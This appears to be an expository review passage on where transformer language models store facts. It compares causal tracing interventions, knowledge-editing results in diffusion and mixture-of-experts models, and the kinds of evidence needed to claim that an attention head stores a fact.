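Most of this evidence comes from GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with between 0.1 and 14 billion parameters. They used 100 CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly, and compared attention with MLP layers at the last subject token in three ways:

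| Intervention | Starting point | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | Corrupted run | Put back the layer's clean output | Whether this output is enough to recover the answer |
| Severing | Corrupted run with one clean vector restored | Hold later attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values | Whether the restored vector works through those layers |
| Zeroing | Clean run | Set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero | Whether the model loses information about the subject without them |

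Restoring early MLP layers had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention layers had large effects, concentrated in layer 4.

Severing gave a different result. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the restoring effect had been most concentrated, and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
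|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In the severing test, attention hardly mattered in the two Qwen-based models. But zeroing their early attention layers caused a substantial loss, as zeroing early MLP layers did in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. Choe and colleagues trust zeroing more because, they argue, severing fails to suppress attention when information can take other routes. They conclude that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

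The divide between families is less clear in the other 13 models. Restoring also pointed to early attention in GPT-2 Large, and to both kinds of layer across the Qwen family. Zeroing pointed to early attention in Llama-3.2-3B and gave inconsistent results in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen. The size of the MLP layers, the number of heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary size did not predict which pattern a model would show.

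The zeroing result also uses a different score. For restoring and severing, Choe and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. For zeroing, they took the model's 50 top tokens for the subject and counted how many were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about it. For the Eiffel Tower, "iron" might count as well as "Paris". A fall in this score means the model has lost information about the subject in general, which may or may not include the fact in the prompt.

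### Why the three interventions can disagree

The Qwen pattern could arise even if attention stored nothing. For example, an early attention layer might copy "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", where an MLP layer looks up "Paris" from the two words together. The three interventions on the attention layer would then have the following results.

- Restoring its clean output gives the MLP layer a clean copy of "Eiffel". The MLP layer looks up "Paris", and the answer comes back.
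- Severing it changes very little. The researchers have restored only the vector at "Tower", and "Eiffel" is still noisy, so the attention layer copies mostly noise whether they sever it or not. If they restore the vector after the copying, the clean copy is already in it.
- Zeroing it in the clean run means that "Eiffel" never reaches "Tower", and recall fails.

Severing the MLP layer, by contrast, does a lot of damage, because an MLP layer reads only the vector at its own position, which the researchers have just restored. The test is therefore biased against finding that attention matters. The same bias affects the 2022 experiment, where severing attention made little difference.

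Choe and colleagues tested whether subjects of several tokens explain their result by repeating the restoring experiment with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token. Early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models, so copying between the subject's tokens can't be the whole explanation. But a head can also attend to its own position. Restoring its output would then put a clean trace of the subject's name back into the noisy vector, and later MLP layers could look up the answer from that trace. Severing the MLP layers has a large effect in these models, which suggests that those layers are still responsible for much of the recall.

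### Storing and transporting

To tell whether a head stores a fact or transports it, researchers need to know what the head reads at "Tower" and what it writes at "in". A head may also transport only the subject's identity, which later layers then use to look up the attribute:

| What turns the subject into "Paris" | Head's input at "Tower" contains "Paris" | Head's output favours "Paris" directly |
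|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | Yes | Yes |
| The head's own weights | No | Yes |
| Later MLP layers | No | No |

The direct effect fills in the last column. The middle column is harder to fill in, because the input may contain the answer in a form that the unembedding doesn't reveal. Researchers can check for this by training a simple linear readout on the vectors for some landmarks and testing it on others. If it predicts the right cities for the new landmarks, their vectors must already have contained the answer, since the readout wasn't trained on them. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) cites earlier work in which an approximately linear map could decode the attribute from the subject's last token for many relations. A head is also a linear map when its attention weights are fixed, so a head that appears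 to look up capitals may be reading them from its input.

The transformer architecture doesn't determine whether facts are stored in MLP layers or in attention. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a small transformer can select the right attribute with an MLP and uniform attention, or with one attention head per relation and no MLP. Surveys differ on what trained models do. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the probing and editing results as strong evidence for storage in MLP layers, while *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) presents storage in MLP layers and storage in attention as rival hypotheses.

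### Checks in diffusion models and mixtures of experts

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing with editing in masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over several steps, reading the text on both sides of each blank. The study matched two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of the same size.

The traced peak was again in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, but in the diffusion models it was more spread out, and it was weaker even for facts that the models predicted with equal confidence. Early attention also contributed in Qwen2.5-7B and in Dream, which started from Qwen's weights, but less than the MLP layers did. This is a reason for caution about the claim that Qwen-based models store their facts mainly in attention.

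The researchers then edited 500 facts at a time, at different tokens and layers. In both diffusion models, edits worked best at the last subject token and much worse at tokens after the subject. Early-to-middle layers worked best. Tracing had identified roughly the same range, but not precisely enough to pick the layers, so the researchers chose them by trying them out.

The same study shows that a failed edit is weak evidence against a location. Edits in LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% when it was four tokens long. In the matched Llama model, success fell only from 98% to 89%. The researchers had optimised each LLaDA edit for a completely blank answer, but the answer is no longer blank once the model has filled in the first token. When they also optimised for partly filled answers, success on four-token answers rose to 73%, with the edits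 in the same layers as before.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router picks several experts in each layer for every token, so we can also ask which expert within a layer stores the fact. Lu and colleagues first found the layer whose clean output at the last position best restored the answer, then compared the experts in that layer. In layer 44 of Qwen3, the selected expert restored 0.400 logits more than the other active experts on average, and still restored 0.188 more when all the experts' contributions were scaled to equal size. In layer 19 of Mixtral, the selected expert restored less than the other active expert, but the pair chosen by the router restored 0.303 logits more than random pairs.

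A large effect for a layer can therefore come from one member or from a combination, and the layer's score isn't enough to tell which. The same is true of an attention layer and its heads. Lu and colleagues state that their results don't identify where the model stores knowledge. They also intervened at the last position, where the model produces its answer, rather than at the subject, where Meng and colleagues place the lookup.

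### A ladder of claims

The claims that researchers make about a head can be arranged by how much evidence they need:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Removing the head lowers the margin on these prompts | A correctly placed ablation, with both logit differences and their spread |
| The head matters more than similar heads do | The drop recurs on held-out facts and new phrasings, and matched controls have smaller drops |
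| The effect is specific to the fact | Unrelated tasks survive the ablation, and the head's output from another fact doesn't support this answer |
| The head's output is sufficient | Restoring it in the corrupted run brings the answer back |
| The head works in a particular way | Separate tests of where it attends, what it reads, what it writes and which later layers use it |
| The head's weights store the fact | The attribute is missing from the head's input and present in its output, and changing those weights changes this fact under every phrasing but leaves others alone |

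These claims are partly independent. A necessary component is often not sufficient, and a head with a backup may be sufficient without being necessary. The study by Niwa and colleagues supports the second claim for a group of heads, and the evidence on the Qwen3 expert supports much of the third and part of the fourth.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests how far one kind of evidence supports another. It studies attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on simple computations, and uses facts only as a control. In Qwen, ablating five heads badly damaged arithmetic with clock times. A simple readout identified the type of task from the heads' outputs, and restoring the leading head's clean output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head.

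This looks like a head that represents the operation. Quirke tested this by moving the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head had carried something about the prompt in general. None of the heads Quirke tested passed, although the full test covered only about half of the combinations of model and task. The method was also never shown to detect such a transfer between heads in a real model, so the failures don't prove that no head carries an operation.

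For factual recall, the equivalent test would insert a head's output from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt. If the head carries the location, "Paris" should rise relative to "Rome". The same head's output from a prompt about Big Ben should instead raise "London" relative to "Rome". If it raises "Paris" as much as the Eiffel Tower output does, the insertion has only weakened "Rome".

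Quirke also reviews ways this kind of evidence has misled researchers. A readout can recover information that the model never uses. An edit to part of a component's output can change the answer through a dormant pathway, one that plays no role when the model answers normally. Restoring an output could also bring back "Paris" through a dormant pathway, so sufficiency and mechanism need separate rungs.

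### Can a fact have a location?

Hochman and colleagues argue that facts are too spread out to have a specific location. They studied which layers have to process the subject's tokens before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can answer a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they found the earliest layer after which the subject's vector needs no further processing. Then they passed the vector through only some of the earlier layers, skipping as many as they could at each step, and filled the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates.

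Every layer left in the resulting path was necessary, though a shorter path might exist. For most facts, the path had several layers, often with gaps between them. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found at least one alternative path for most facts, usually longer and deeper. They think this could explain why tracing and editing disagree, because an edit succeeds by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored.

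The alternative paths show what the model can do when researchers feed one layer's output straight into a much later layer, which never happens in normal use. Each step in a path is a whole layer, including both attention and MLP, so we can't tell from the paths whether heads or MLP weights supplied the fact.

Other studies find that the location depends on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models organise facts partly by the format of the task. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J and found peaks in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, but in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of the same rules. If many heads each make a small, additive contribution to an answer, as in Pythia-2.8b, no single head stores the fact.

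The case for localisation is strongest for the movement of information. Tracing, blocked attention and direct edits all identify the last subject token as important, in models as different as GPT-2 and LLaDA. Knowing which heads carry information from that token to the answer is useful even if we don't know which weights supplied it. Researchers can use those heads to predict which prompts an ablation will affect, or to narrow down where the lookup happens.

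Some evidence also supports compact storage. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to a particular person or thing, and found candidates in the early layers of all seven models tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, these neurons responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages, and intervening on them had clear effects. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models.

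These neurons and the scattered paths could both be real, since a few early neurons may identify the subject while many later layers add its attributes. If so, finding the neuron for Angela Merkel would give little evidence about where the model stores her mother tongue.
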